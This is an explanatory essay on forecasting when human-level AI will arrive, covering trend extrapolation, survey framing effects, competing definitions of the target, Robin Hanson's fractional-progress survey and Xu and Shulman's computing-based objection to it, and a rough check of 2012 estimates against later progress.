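# Estimating the rate of progress toward human-level AI and checking the forecasts

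## The measure, rate and target behind a forecast of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Many writers call such machines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these estimates, which range from the next few years to well into the next century. Forecasters survey AI researchers, pool the guesses of volunteers on forecasting websites, compare the growth of computing power with the amount a mind might need, extend the trend in AI systems' results, or estimate the probability that AGI will arrive in each year.

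The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), traces how later forecasters brought in measured quantities. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the computing capacity of the brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described brain emulation as another route to human-level AI, and in the same period surveys began to quantify researchers' opinions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for the funder Open Philanthropy used biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level system and when that much would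 be available. Surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models have all since moved toward earlier dates, though Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has hardly any forecasts with known outcomes to judge its methods by.

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Building one means copying a brain instead of designing a mind, so the date of the first emulation depends on brain scanning and neuroscience as well as on computing.

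### From a trend to a date

A forecast based on a trend combines a measure of progress, the rate at which that measure grows, and a target value that counts as human level. These three are enough to calculate the forecast date.

Sarma and colleagues describe a forecast by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Its measure was the scores of language models on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events in politics, finance and other fields. Its rate was a constant yearly gain, and its target was the score of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting such events. At that rate, the models would reach the superforecasters' score around late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. This target is a measured score for one narrow skill, and forecasters of human-level AI rarely have a measured target. The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers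 what share of the distance to human ability their field had covered, which sets the target at 100% but leaves the measure to their judgement. Forecasters who use hardware as the measure have to guess how much computing a mind requires.

An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed form of growth. Suppose a laboratory records the longest contract that a program can check without a mistake. The record is 10 pages in 2020 and 20 pages in 2024, and the laboratory decides that 160 pages is human level.

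Linear extrapolation assumes that the program keeps gaining the same amount each year, here 2.5 pages. From 20 pages the remaining wait is

$$\frac{160-20}{2.5} = 56 \text{ years,}$$

which puts human level in 2080. Exponential growth means growth by the same factor each year. The record doubled in four years, so the doubling time is four years, and the program needs three more doublings to get from 20 to 160:

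$$4 \times \log_2\frac{160}{20} = 12 \text{ years,}$$

or 2036. The measurements and the target are identical, and the dates are 44 years apart.

| Year | Linear (pages) | Exponential (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 10 |
| 2024 | 20 | 20 |
| 2028 | 30 | 40 |
| 2032 | 40 | 80 |
| 2036 | 50 | 160 |
| 2080 | 160 | 327,680 |

Both assumptions fit the two measurements exactly. A third measurement, in 2028, would begin to distinguish them, long before either final date. The last row is also a reason for some care with exponentials, because nobody writes contracts of that length and few quantities double fourteen times without meeting some obstacle.

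An error in the target also changes the forecast much more under linear growth than under exponential growth. Suppose the laboratory set the target too low by a factor of ten, and human level is really 1,600 pages. Under exponential growth this adds a little over three doublings, about 13 years. Under linear growth it adds 576 years. Forecasters who assume exponential growth can therefore use a rough target, but they need a roughly correct doubling time, because the whole wait is proportional to it. If the doubling time is six years instead of four, the 12-year wait becomes 18 years.

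Forecasters who are unsure what level of a measure their target requires can choose a different measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an AI system could take over coding at an AI company. One method extends the trend in time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that AI completes at a stated success rate. Another extends the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters think they know much better what uplift such a system would bring than what time horizon it would need. They also expect growth to be faster than exponential, with each doubling quicker than the one before, and that assumption matters much more when they use time horizons. Each forecaster weights three such methods and the model combines the results, so the published date depends on their judgement about measures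 as well as on a trend.

### What the date in a forecast means

A median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, so half of the probability falls after it, sometimes long after. In October 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median of June 2033 for what it calls general AI, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. That range extends twelve years after the median but less than five years before it.

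Forecasters can also fix the year and give the probability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the Metaculus forecast of February 2026 as 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Both figures are points on one curve of probability against year, so in principle it makes no difference whether a forecaster starts from the years or the probabilities.

Forecasts of human-level AI can differ greatly depending on whether a survey asks for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for AI Impacts. Half of the respondents received years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a year for each. Grace and colleagues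 fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away among respondents who received years and 17 years away among those who received probabilities. Earlier surveys showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so their published date gives the two equal weight.

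Some forecast dates assume that human-level AI will arrive at all. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked a panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave the event an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

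The chance of arrival by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so it would be wrong to quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". The overall chance reaches 50% in the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (50 divided by 80). That is midway between the 50% and 75% marks, or about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between them. This is only approximate, because medians from separate questions need not combine so neatly, but it shows that including the condition makes the even-chance date several years later.

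Other conditions on these forecasts are easier to miss. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes wars and collapses. The AI Futures forecasts are conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not show that they were wrong.

Some statements carry no probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) for Google DeepMind, is about systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it "plausible" that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. That forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, though it may be all they need for their purpose, which is to have safety measures ready in time.

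### What counts as human level

Grace and colleagues defined the target in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They concern what machines could do, whether or not anybody adopts them.

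The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. One would expect the two sets of dates to be close, because occupations consist of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series, also found that respondents placed full automation much later than HLMI, with a 50% chance only after 122 years.

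Grace and colleagues offer several explanations and commit to none. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption. Respondents asked about labour had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have had physical work in mind, or have thought about adoption despite the wording. 80,000 Hours adds that respondents may not have been thinking carefully. Whatever the cause, a 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly synonymous questions makes it unlikely that the survey recorded dates researchers had already settled on.

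The definition of HLMI also varies between studies. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, use it for a machine that equals or beats the typical person in most occupations, a much lower bar than beating workers at every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), HLMI stands for human-level machine intelligence, and one group of respondents had to imagine machines that collectively do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Specialists mix up these definitions. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their review and checked the text themselves, at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the dates that Grace and colleagues collected. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment in the economy, although the survey question expressly ruled out that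 requirement.

Forecasting platforms need a more precise target, because an administrator eventually has to resolve each question, which means declaring an outcome under rules fixed in advance. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives the rules for "general AI" as they stood in March 2026, when the median forecast was September 2032. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, in which expert-minded judges try to expose it. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable robotic parts and human-readable instructions. It must average at least 90% on a broad set of question-and-answer tests. The blog Forecasting AI Futures lists the remaining condition, a threshold score on the programming benchmark APPS.

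80,000 Hours argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it includes the model car task. Robotics lags, and a system could do remote office work or assist scientists without being able to build anything. It is too loose because it doesn't test for long projects or original scientific insight, so a system might qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires no robot but sets a far higher standard for office work. Its panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

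Changing the definition can move the forecast date by years, even among users of one website. Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a weakly general system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of an American college admission test from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In October 2025, the median forecast for this question was October 2027, more than five years before the median for general AI.

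Definitions also differ in which stage they refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and its measurable effects on the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

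Without a definition, nobody can tell whether either of them was right. Imagine that in 2030 a system writes excellent software and passes every professional examination, but cannot assemble the model car or run a project for a month unsupervised. Somebody who had forecast "human-level AI by 2030" could claim success, a sceptic could claim the forecast had failed, and no further fact about the system would settle the dispute. The weakly general question shows the advantage of fixed rules. Its median was January 2026 at the time of The Decoder's article, but in June 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median of 23 June 2028. Anyone can therefore check that the earlier median date passed with the question unresolved, although this does not prove the forecast unreasonable, since a median leaves half the probability for later dates.

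## Asking researchers how far their field has come

Without an agreed test for human-level AI, forecasters can ask people who have watched one part of the field for a long time. *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) proposed asking them for fractional progress, the share of the distance from a starting point to human-level ability that their field has covered in a stated period. Hanson wanted people with twenty years in one subfield, and he also asked them whether progress had sped up.

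Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, and he wrote the post after returning to a conference on probability methods in AI. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences true and 8% as describing a salient event. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem but still far from human ability. For the probability-related areas he knew best, he guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He concluded that if their answer was typical, human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

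Over the next five years he put the question to experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events. He wanted them to judge each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area in which AI has done well and call it a field. A survey of such areas would exaggerate progress.

The last column of the table gives the wait that each answer implies, counted from the year of the answer, if the field keeps to the same pace.

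| Year | Respondent | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 380 |
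| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | faster | 380 |
| 2012 | Hanson and a few colleagues | Probability methods | 5–10% | steady | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 180 |
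| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | faster | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | past human level 20 years before | not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | at human level 20 years before, past it since | not given | 0 |

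The calculation is a linear extrapolation. If a field covers a share $f$ of the distance in $n$ years, the whole distance takes $n/f$ years, and the wait that remains is

$$\frac{n}{f} - n.$$

If a field has covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years, the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years at that rate. An answer of 5% in 2012 therefore leaves 380 years and puts human level in 2392. That is 372 years from 2020, which is the median that the research group AI Impacts later calculated from the answers Hanson collected.

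Dividing by a small share makes the result very sensitive to the answer. A respondent who says 4% instead of 5% adds 100 years to the estimated wait, and one who says 6% subtracts 67. Nobody can judge a field's progress to within one percentage point, and the respondents did not try to; nearly all chose 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%.

A few respondents judged almost the same field, so their answers give a rough check on how well such judgements agree. Cardie's 20% for language processing and Kautz's 10% for language put human level 80 and 180 years away. The answers differ far more on constraints, where a program has to find values that satisfy many conditions at once, as in making a timetable. Faltings thought AI was already past human level there twenty years earlier, and Kautz thought it was at human level then and had since gone beyond it. Rossi thought it had covered only a tenth of the distance.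 Hanson's question can be read in two ways, so Rossi may have had in mind all of human reasoning about constraints, including working out what the constraints are, while Faltings and Kautz meant solving a problem that somebody had already written down.

Peter Norvig of Google told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that computers far surpassed people at recalling a relevant fact or page, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which tabulates the answers, lists him without a percentage. Nobody can extrapolate from "from unusable to usable", though it may describe the progress better than a percentage would.

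Of the nine respondents who described the pace of progress, four said it had sped up, three said it was steady and two said it had slowed. The AI Impacts page marks all four reports of acceleration in its table but mentions only one in its text. All four date from 2014 or later, and three of these respondents had noticed the change only in the previous few years. Hanson's first respondents answered in 2012, too early to have seen much of it.

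Even a slight acceleration has a large effect over such long periods. Suppose that a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 3% in the next. Its veterans would report 5% in twenty years, and linear extrapolation would give 380 more years. But if each decade keeps bringing one and a half times the progress of the decade before, the field covers 4.5% in the third decade, 6.8% in the fourth and 34% in the eighth, by which time it has covered nearly the whole distance. The wait is then about 60 years, but respondents could detect the acceleration only if they could tell 2% from 3%.

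### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question to many more people in its survey of machine learning researchers, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then considered three levels: where the area was when they started (A), where it was now (B), and where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area" (C). They estimated how much of the distance from A to C the area had covered, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there.

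Since people had started at different times, AI Impacts divided each person's years in the area by the share of progress they said had been made in that time. It then subtracted the years already worked to get the years left in 2016, and four more to get the years left in 2020. Someone who had worked for six years and answered 15% would have 40 years in all, with 34 left in 2016 and 30 left in 2020. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) reports the medians.

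| Group | Responses | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| Area is the whole of machine learning | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrower area | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The same method therefore gives a wait of 36 years or 372, depending on who answers. To turn these figures into a date, AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It acknowledges that a few subfields might be enough, or that human-level AI might need a subfield that does not exist yet. Hanson would choose a later point than the median, because he thinks a broadly capable system needs most subfields.

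Of the 2016 respondents, 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and about a tenth thought it had been slower. If the acceleration continued, human-level AI would arrive earlier than all of these dates.

### Who answered, and which answers counted

Hanson suggested that the 2016 results were so much earlier than his because he had asked only people with twenty years' experience. Limiting the 2016 sample to such people raises the median from 36 years to 142, so experience accounts for part of the difference. But only eight respondents had been in their area that long, and the median of eight answers depends on the two in the middle. A gap of 230 years remains. The choice of fields may explain some of it, since AI Impacts surveyed only machine learning researchers, while Hanson also asked about areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

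AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans' answers imply longer waits. Most progress may have been recent, so that a veteran's twenty years include many slow ones, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The figures are also consistent with a third explanation, that people tend to name about the same share however long they have been in a field. The calculation would then give longer waits for longer careers whatever is happening in AI. An answer of 13% from a researcher with six years in the field, the median in the sample, produces the overall median wait, and an answer of 12% from one with exactly twenty years produces the veterans' median.

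In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson defended his preference for veterans by arguing that people think differently about abstract, distant matters than about concrete ones close at hand. Someone asked to name a date for AI in general relies on a simple theory and neglects messy details. Someone asked how far the field has come on problems they have worked on for twenty years remembers the obstacles that nobody has overcome. This argument is a good reason to ask about progress instead of dates. It gives less support to the long waits, because seniority had no significant effect on the dates researchers gave for human-level AI in the 2016 survey, according to a regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Either veterans are more pessimistic only when they think about their own field, as Hanson's theory would predict, or they are no more pessimistic than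 anybody else and the long waits come from dividing a long career by a small share of progress.

The 2016 respondents were also less experienced than the people who did not reply, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 for a random sample of non-respondents. AI Impacts and its collaborators had invited everyone who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. The paper calls differences of this kind small, which is fair for directly forecast dates, since seniority hardly affected them. But the forecasts based on fractional progress differed by 62 years between respondents with more and less than ten years' experience, so a more senior sample would probably have produced a later median.

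AI Impacts excluded answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know how much remained in fields that had not reached human level, which left 107 of 111 responses. Counting the four excluded answers as zero years from human level would move the overall median by only two places in the ranking, but even one of them could considerably affect the result for the eight veterans.

A less visible selection effect occurs before anyone replies. Researchers tend to leave a task once AI masters it, so a survey of people now working in AI will include few who work on problems that computers have solved. Hanson's rule about judging fields as they once were keeps respondents from choosing the successful areas in hindsight, but it doesn't correct for the absence of researchers who have moved on.

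The group sizes AI Impacts gives for the broad and narrow areas must include an error. It lists 69 respondents for machine learning as a whole and 70 for narrower areas, a total of 139, but the calculation used only 107 responses. (The groups by experience, 38 and 69, do add up to 107.) If the broad and narrow groups do not overlap, either the broad one had 37 members or the narrow one had 38. The 12-year gap between their medians is odd in any case. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level only when all its parts do, its date cannot be the earlier one.

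Respondents may also have changed their idea of how far the field has to go. *The AI Progress Paradox*, on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how each success, from image recognition to the bar exam, has expanded people's understanding of what human-level AI would involve, so the remaining work seems to grow almost as fast as the field completes it. Someone who once thought a problem had ten parts, and has seen AI solve two, might now think it has forty. Their answer would then fall from 20% to 5%, even though AI has solved the same two parts.

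### The computing behind the progress

Linear extrapolation assumes that the future will resemble the past. In the twenty years before Hanson's survey, the computing available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. The AI researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman argue that his method therefore assumes centuries of similar growth, and that the total increase would be absurd.

Their first example is a saver who has \$1, earns 10% a year and wants \$10 billion, which takes about 241 years. A natural way to measure progress is as a share of the \$10 billion. By that measure, the saver is 10% of the way there at \$1 billion, after 217 years. Hanson's calculation would then multiply 217 by ten and forecast a total of about 2,170 years, although only 24 years remain. Counting factors of ten instead gives a much better forecast. There are ten factors of ten between \$1 and \$10 billion, so the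 saver is 10% of the way there at \$10, after 24 years. Multiplying 24 by ten gives 240 years, very close to the true total.

Neither survey specified which kind of scale to use. If the researchers thought of progress the way the saver counts dollars, their small percentages could be compatible with a short wait. If they thought in factors of ten, or something similar, Hanson's division is reasonable.

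Xu and Shulman then work out what 372 more years of past trends would mean. They assume that the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year, that spending on the largest training run grows in step, and that the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Spending then grows by a factor of

$$1.035^{372} \approx 10^{5.6},$$

which they round down to $10^5$, and each dollar buys

$$10^{372/7.7} \approx 10^{48}$$

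times as much computing. Together that is a factor of $10^{53}$. Training GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The largest training run of the 2390s would use $10^{76}$.

These assumptions are conservative in one respect, because they leave out the growing share of the economy that companies spend on AI. Yet OpenAI researchers had found that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year.

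Xu and Shulman know that computers could not really improve that much. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and all the sunlight that has reached the Earth since it formed would supply enough energy for only about $10^{55}$ erasures at room temperature. They also apply the same trends to the 142-year wait from the 2016 veterans and get $10^{43}$ FLOP, which they consider comparable to the computing in all the evolution that led to human intelligence. The 372-year figure is $10^{33}$ times larger. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so engineers seem very unlikely to need that much more computing.

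Researchers who reported 5% progress had seen a thousandfold increase in computing, and the linear method assumes that every further 5% requires another thousandfold increase. If human-level AI requires far less than the $10^{76}$ FLOP this implies, the rate cannot be constant. Xu and Shulman conclude that the last few factors of ten in computing bring much more perceived progress than the first few.

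They support this with a comparison between people and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain has more than a tenth as many neurons as ours, and more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans had passed when chimpanzees appeared. Yet an AI system with a chimpanzee's abilities would probably be rated far below 90% of the way to human level. An observer who rated evolution's progress this way would have reported small percentages until very near the end. If progress in AI also comes mostly near the end, that would explain why most of the 2016 respondents saw acceleration.

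Hanson explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. In the 2019 conversation he says that the two species have broadly similar mental capacities, and that a person raised without other people's accumulated knowledge would not do much better than a chimpanzee. In his account, modest improvements, such as closer observation of others and finer control of movement, let our ancestors pass on what they learned, and most of the gap built up as that knowledge accumulated. If so, the comparison is poor evidence that a little more brain brings much more intelligence. It is still an example of small improvements having very large effects once they pass a threshold, which is awkward for anyone who expects steady progress.

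The objection also applies, less strongly, to the 36-year estimate. If training runs had to keep growing tenfold a year for thirty years, they would become $10^{30}$ times larger, which no one could afford. Slower growth in computing would tend to delay human-level AI, while late progress would bring it forward, so Xu and Shulman's argument does not give a date by itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some idea of the delay. It projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2029 if past trends in computing continue, but not until 2033 if spending on computing slows as OpenAI's projections imply.

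### Hanson on hardware and economic growth

Hanson's own explanation of where better algorithms come from makes it hard for him to answer that AI needs ideas more than computers. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he starts by observing that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate. On one production-planning problem he cites, programs became 43 million times faster in 15 years, a factor of about 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. In chess and Go, hardware seemed to account for roughly half of the improvement. There was no obvious reason for the two rates to match, since very large companies make chips, while scattered individuals and small groups invent most algorithms.

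He suggests that hardware drives both. Researchers may have plenty of decent ideas that they cannot explore until computers are fast enough, or they may already know of better algorithms that are worth running only on larger machines. Improvement had slowed in serial chips, which do one operation after another, but not in parallel chips, which do many at once. He therefore predicts that serial algorithms should improve more slowly while parallel algorithms carry on as before, and that progress in all algorithms should slow once parallel hardware also starts improving more slowly.

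Some later analysis fits the second mechanism. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a supplement to a forecast of AI progress, treats the switch from an older type of language network to the transformer, the design behind current language models, as an improvement that helps more as the amount of computing grows. People could have invented the transformer on small machines, but it would have helped them less.

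If Hanson is right about hardware, the thousandfold growth in computing before 2012 contributed to the 5% his respondents estimated, both directly and through the algorithms it made possible. Xu and Shulman assume something close to this.

Hanson differs from them in measuring the wait by economic growth instead of years. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, also on Overcoming Bias, he repeats that the typical subfield needs two to four centuries at past rates. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. Hanson thinks the number of doublings is the better measure because the economy grows mainly through innovation, and progress in AI is part of innovation in general. The estimate in years holds only if the economy keeps growing at its present rate. He expects brain emulations to arrive first and to make the economy double every month or faster.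 If they arrive after ten doublings, the remaining ten would take at most ten months.

Twenty doublings multiply the economy by about a million. That is a lot of growth, but it is not absurd like a factor of $10^{53}$, and someone who thinks in economic doublings may never consider the $10^{76}$ FLOP. Computing, however, used to grow much faster than the economy. While the fields of Hanson's respondents covered their 5%, the economy roughly doubled and computing grew a thousandfold. Hanson expects hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades, and AI to slow with it. Twenty doublings would then bring less progress than he calculates, and human-level AI would need more of them. To the extent that hardware drives progress, a slowdown delays the necessary computing but doesn't reduce how much is needed.

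*Lognormal Jobs*, another Overcoming Bias post, probably gives his best defence of such a large amount. Suppose that a machine needs a certain level of computing to take over each job, and that some jobs need millions of times more than others. Exponential growth in computing would then automate jobs at a fairly steady rate, and Hanson thinks automation has been steady for decades. The same could be true of the problems within a research field, in which case 5% progress in twenty years would be followed by another 5% in the next twenty.

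The distribution he chooses doesn't quite give this result. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve when the horizontal axis counts factors of ten. As computing grows, machines would take over few jobs at first, many in the middle and few again at the end. When they have taken over 5% of the jobs, they are taking over new ones at about a quarter of their rate at the midpoint. A writer at Econlib (2011), replying to Hanson's view that automation is slow and steady, made the same point without the numbers, saying that a long S-curve can look like a straight line near its bottom.

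The width of the curve matters even more. If each 5% of a field's problems takes another thousandfold increase in computing, the whole set spans about 60 orders of magnitude of computing. Hanson's forecast of centuries requires roughly that range. Xu and Shulman argue that the comparison with evolution rules it out, because a human brain can, by definition, solve all of these problems.

Hanson also mentions evidence that favours measuring progress against computing. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, looked like a sudden jump to people who plotted the strength of Go programs by year. He recalls an analysis in which plotting strength against computing resources put AlphaGo on trend. Hanson uses this to argue that progress comes in small steps. It is also a reason to distrust extrapolation by year when computing is about to grow faster or slower than before.

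In 2019, Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later summary of his views, quotes him as expecting the next great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". Meanwhile, language systems have improved much faster than Cardie's or Kautz's answers implied.

### If computing is not the bottleneck

Xu and Shulman calculate that 372 years of past trends would make $10^{76}$ FLOP of computing available. We can treat this as the amount human-level AI would need only if growth in computing was a main cause of past progress. If AI instead lacks certain ideas, which people discover at a steady rate without help from faster machines, the last idea could still arrive after 372 years. Most of the computing available by then would be unnecessary, so the $10^{76}$ FLOP would be no argument against the date.

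The 2016 respondents thought that computing mattered. AI Impacts asked some of them to imagine that the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over the previous decade instead of 20, which is about half the fall on a logarithmic scale. The median respondent thought that AI would have made 50% less progress. The estimated loss was also 50% for half as much progress in algorithms, and it was 40% for half the effort on training data, 40% for half the funding and 30% for half the researchers. If these inputs made separate contributions that simply added up, halving all of them would halve progress, so the five losses would total 50% rather than 210%. The categories overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and computers, but the answers also suggest that respondents thought the inputs depended on each other, with new algorithms worth less when there is no hardware to run them on.

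A forecaster who rejects their view, and Hanson's, still has to explain why new ideas should keep coming at the same rate. The most likely cause is researchers' effort, which is limited. A field of 10,000 researchers that has made steady progress while growing by 4% a year would, after 372 more years of such growth, employ over 20 billion people, more than twice the world's present population. If steady progress depends on a growing workforce, it will slow long before then, and human-level AI will come later than the linear forecast predicts. Hanson reports that research output in some areas has grown only with about the square root of the number of researchers, so a constant workforce might not maintain the pace either.

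Progress could also speed up without better hardware, a possibility that Forethought, a research organisation, considers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they might find software improvements that make AI much more capable on existing computers, and the improved systems would find more. Ideas would be the bottleneck, as the defender of linear extrapolation supposes, but we could not use the rate at which people found them between 1992 and 2012 to predict how quickly machines would.

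The objection becomes stronger if computing and algorithms both matter. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* attributes around half of recent progress to software. Continuing past trends for 372 years means continuing them in both hardware and software, so software that improved as fast as hardware would multiply the value of the extra $10^{53}$ in computing by another enormous factor. Human-level AI would then need even more effective compute (computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) than Xu and Shulman calculated.

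Forecasters can keep Hanson's question and change what they count. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discuss a related extrapolation from the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is very small, and extending its trend would give a forecast of centuries. They reject this method and prefer to ask how many core abilities AI needs to have a very large economic effect, and how many of them it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years. This is still an estimate of fractional progress, and someone has to decide which abilities to list. But other people can see from the list what a forecaster means by the distance, which they can't see from an answer of 5%.

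## How the 2012 estimates compare with later results

Hanson's first respondents answered in 2012, long enough ago for a rough check. His own estimate, for probability methods, was that AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At the same pace, the field's gain between 2012 and 2026 would be between

$$14 \times \frac{5}{20} = 3.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 14 \times \frac{10}{20} = 7$$

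percentage points, for a total of 8.5–17% since the early 1990s. Hanson prefers to measure the wait in doublings of the world economy, but this changes little over so short a period, because the economy has not begun to grow much faster.

The table applies the same calculation to other answers, starting from the year in which each person gave theirs.

| Field | Respondent | Share covered when asked | Expected gain by 2026 (points) | Expected total in 2026 |
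|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 3.5 | 8.5% |
| Knowledge representation | Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 7 | 17% |
| Computer-assisted training | Hall, 2013 | under 1% | under 0.7 | under 2% |
| Natural language processing | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 13 | 33% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | 0.6 at most | under 2% |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 5 | 15% |

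A field that began at 5% and sped up by half every decade would reach human level in about 60 years, but it would have gained only about 7 points since 2012. Nobody could observe the difference between that and the 3.5 points expected at a steady rate, so the check can miss a good deal of acceleration. It can reveal a field that has already covered most of the distance, because at these rates no field should be much more than a third of the way to human level.

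### A review of the oldest answers

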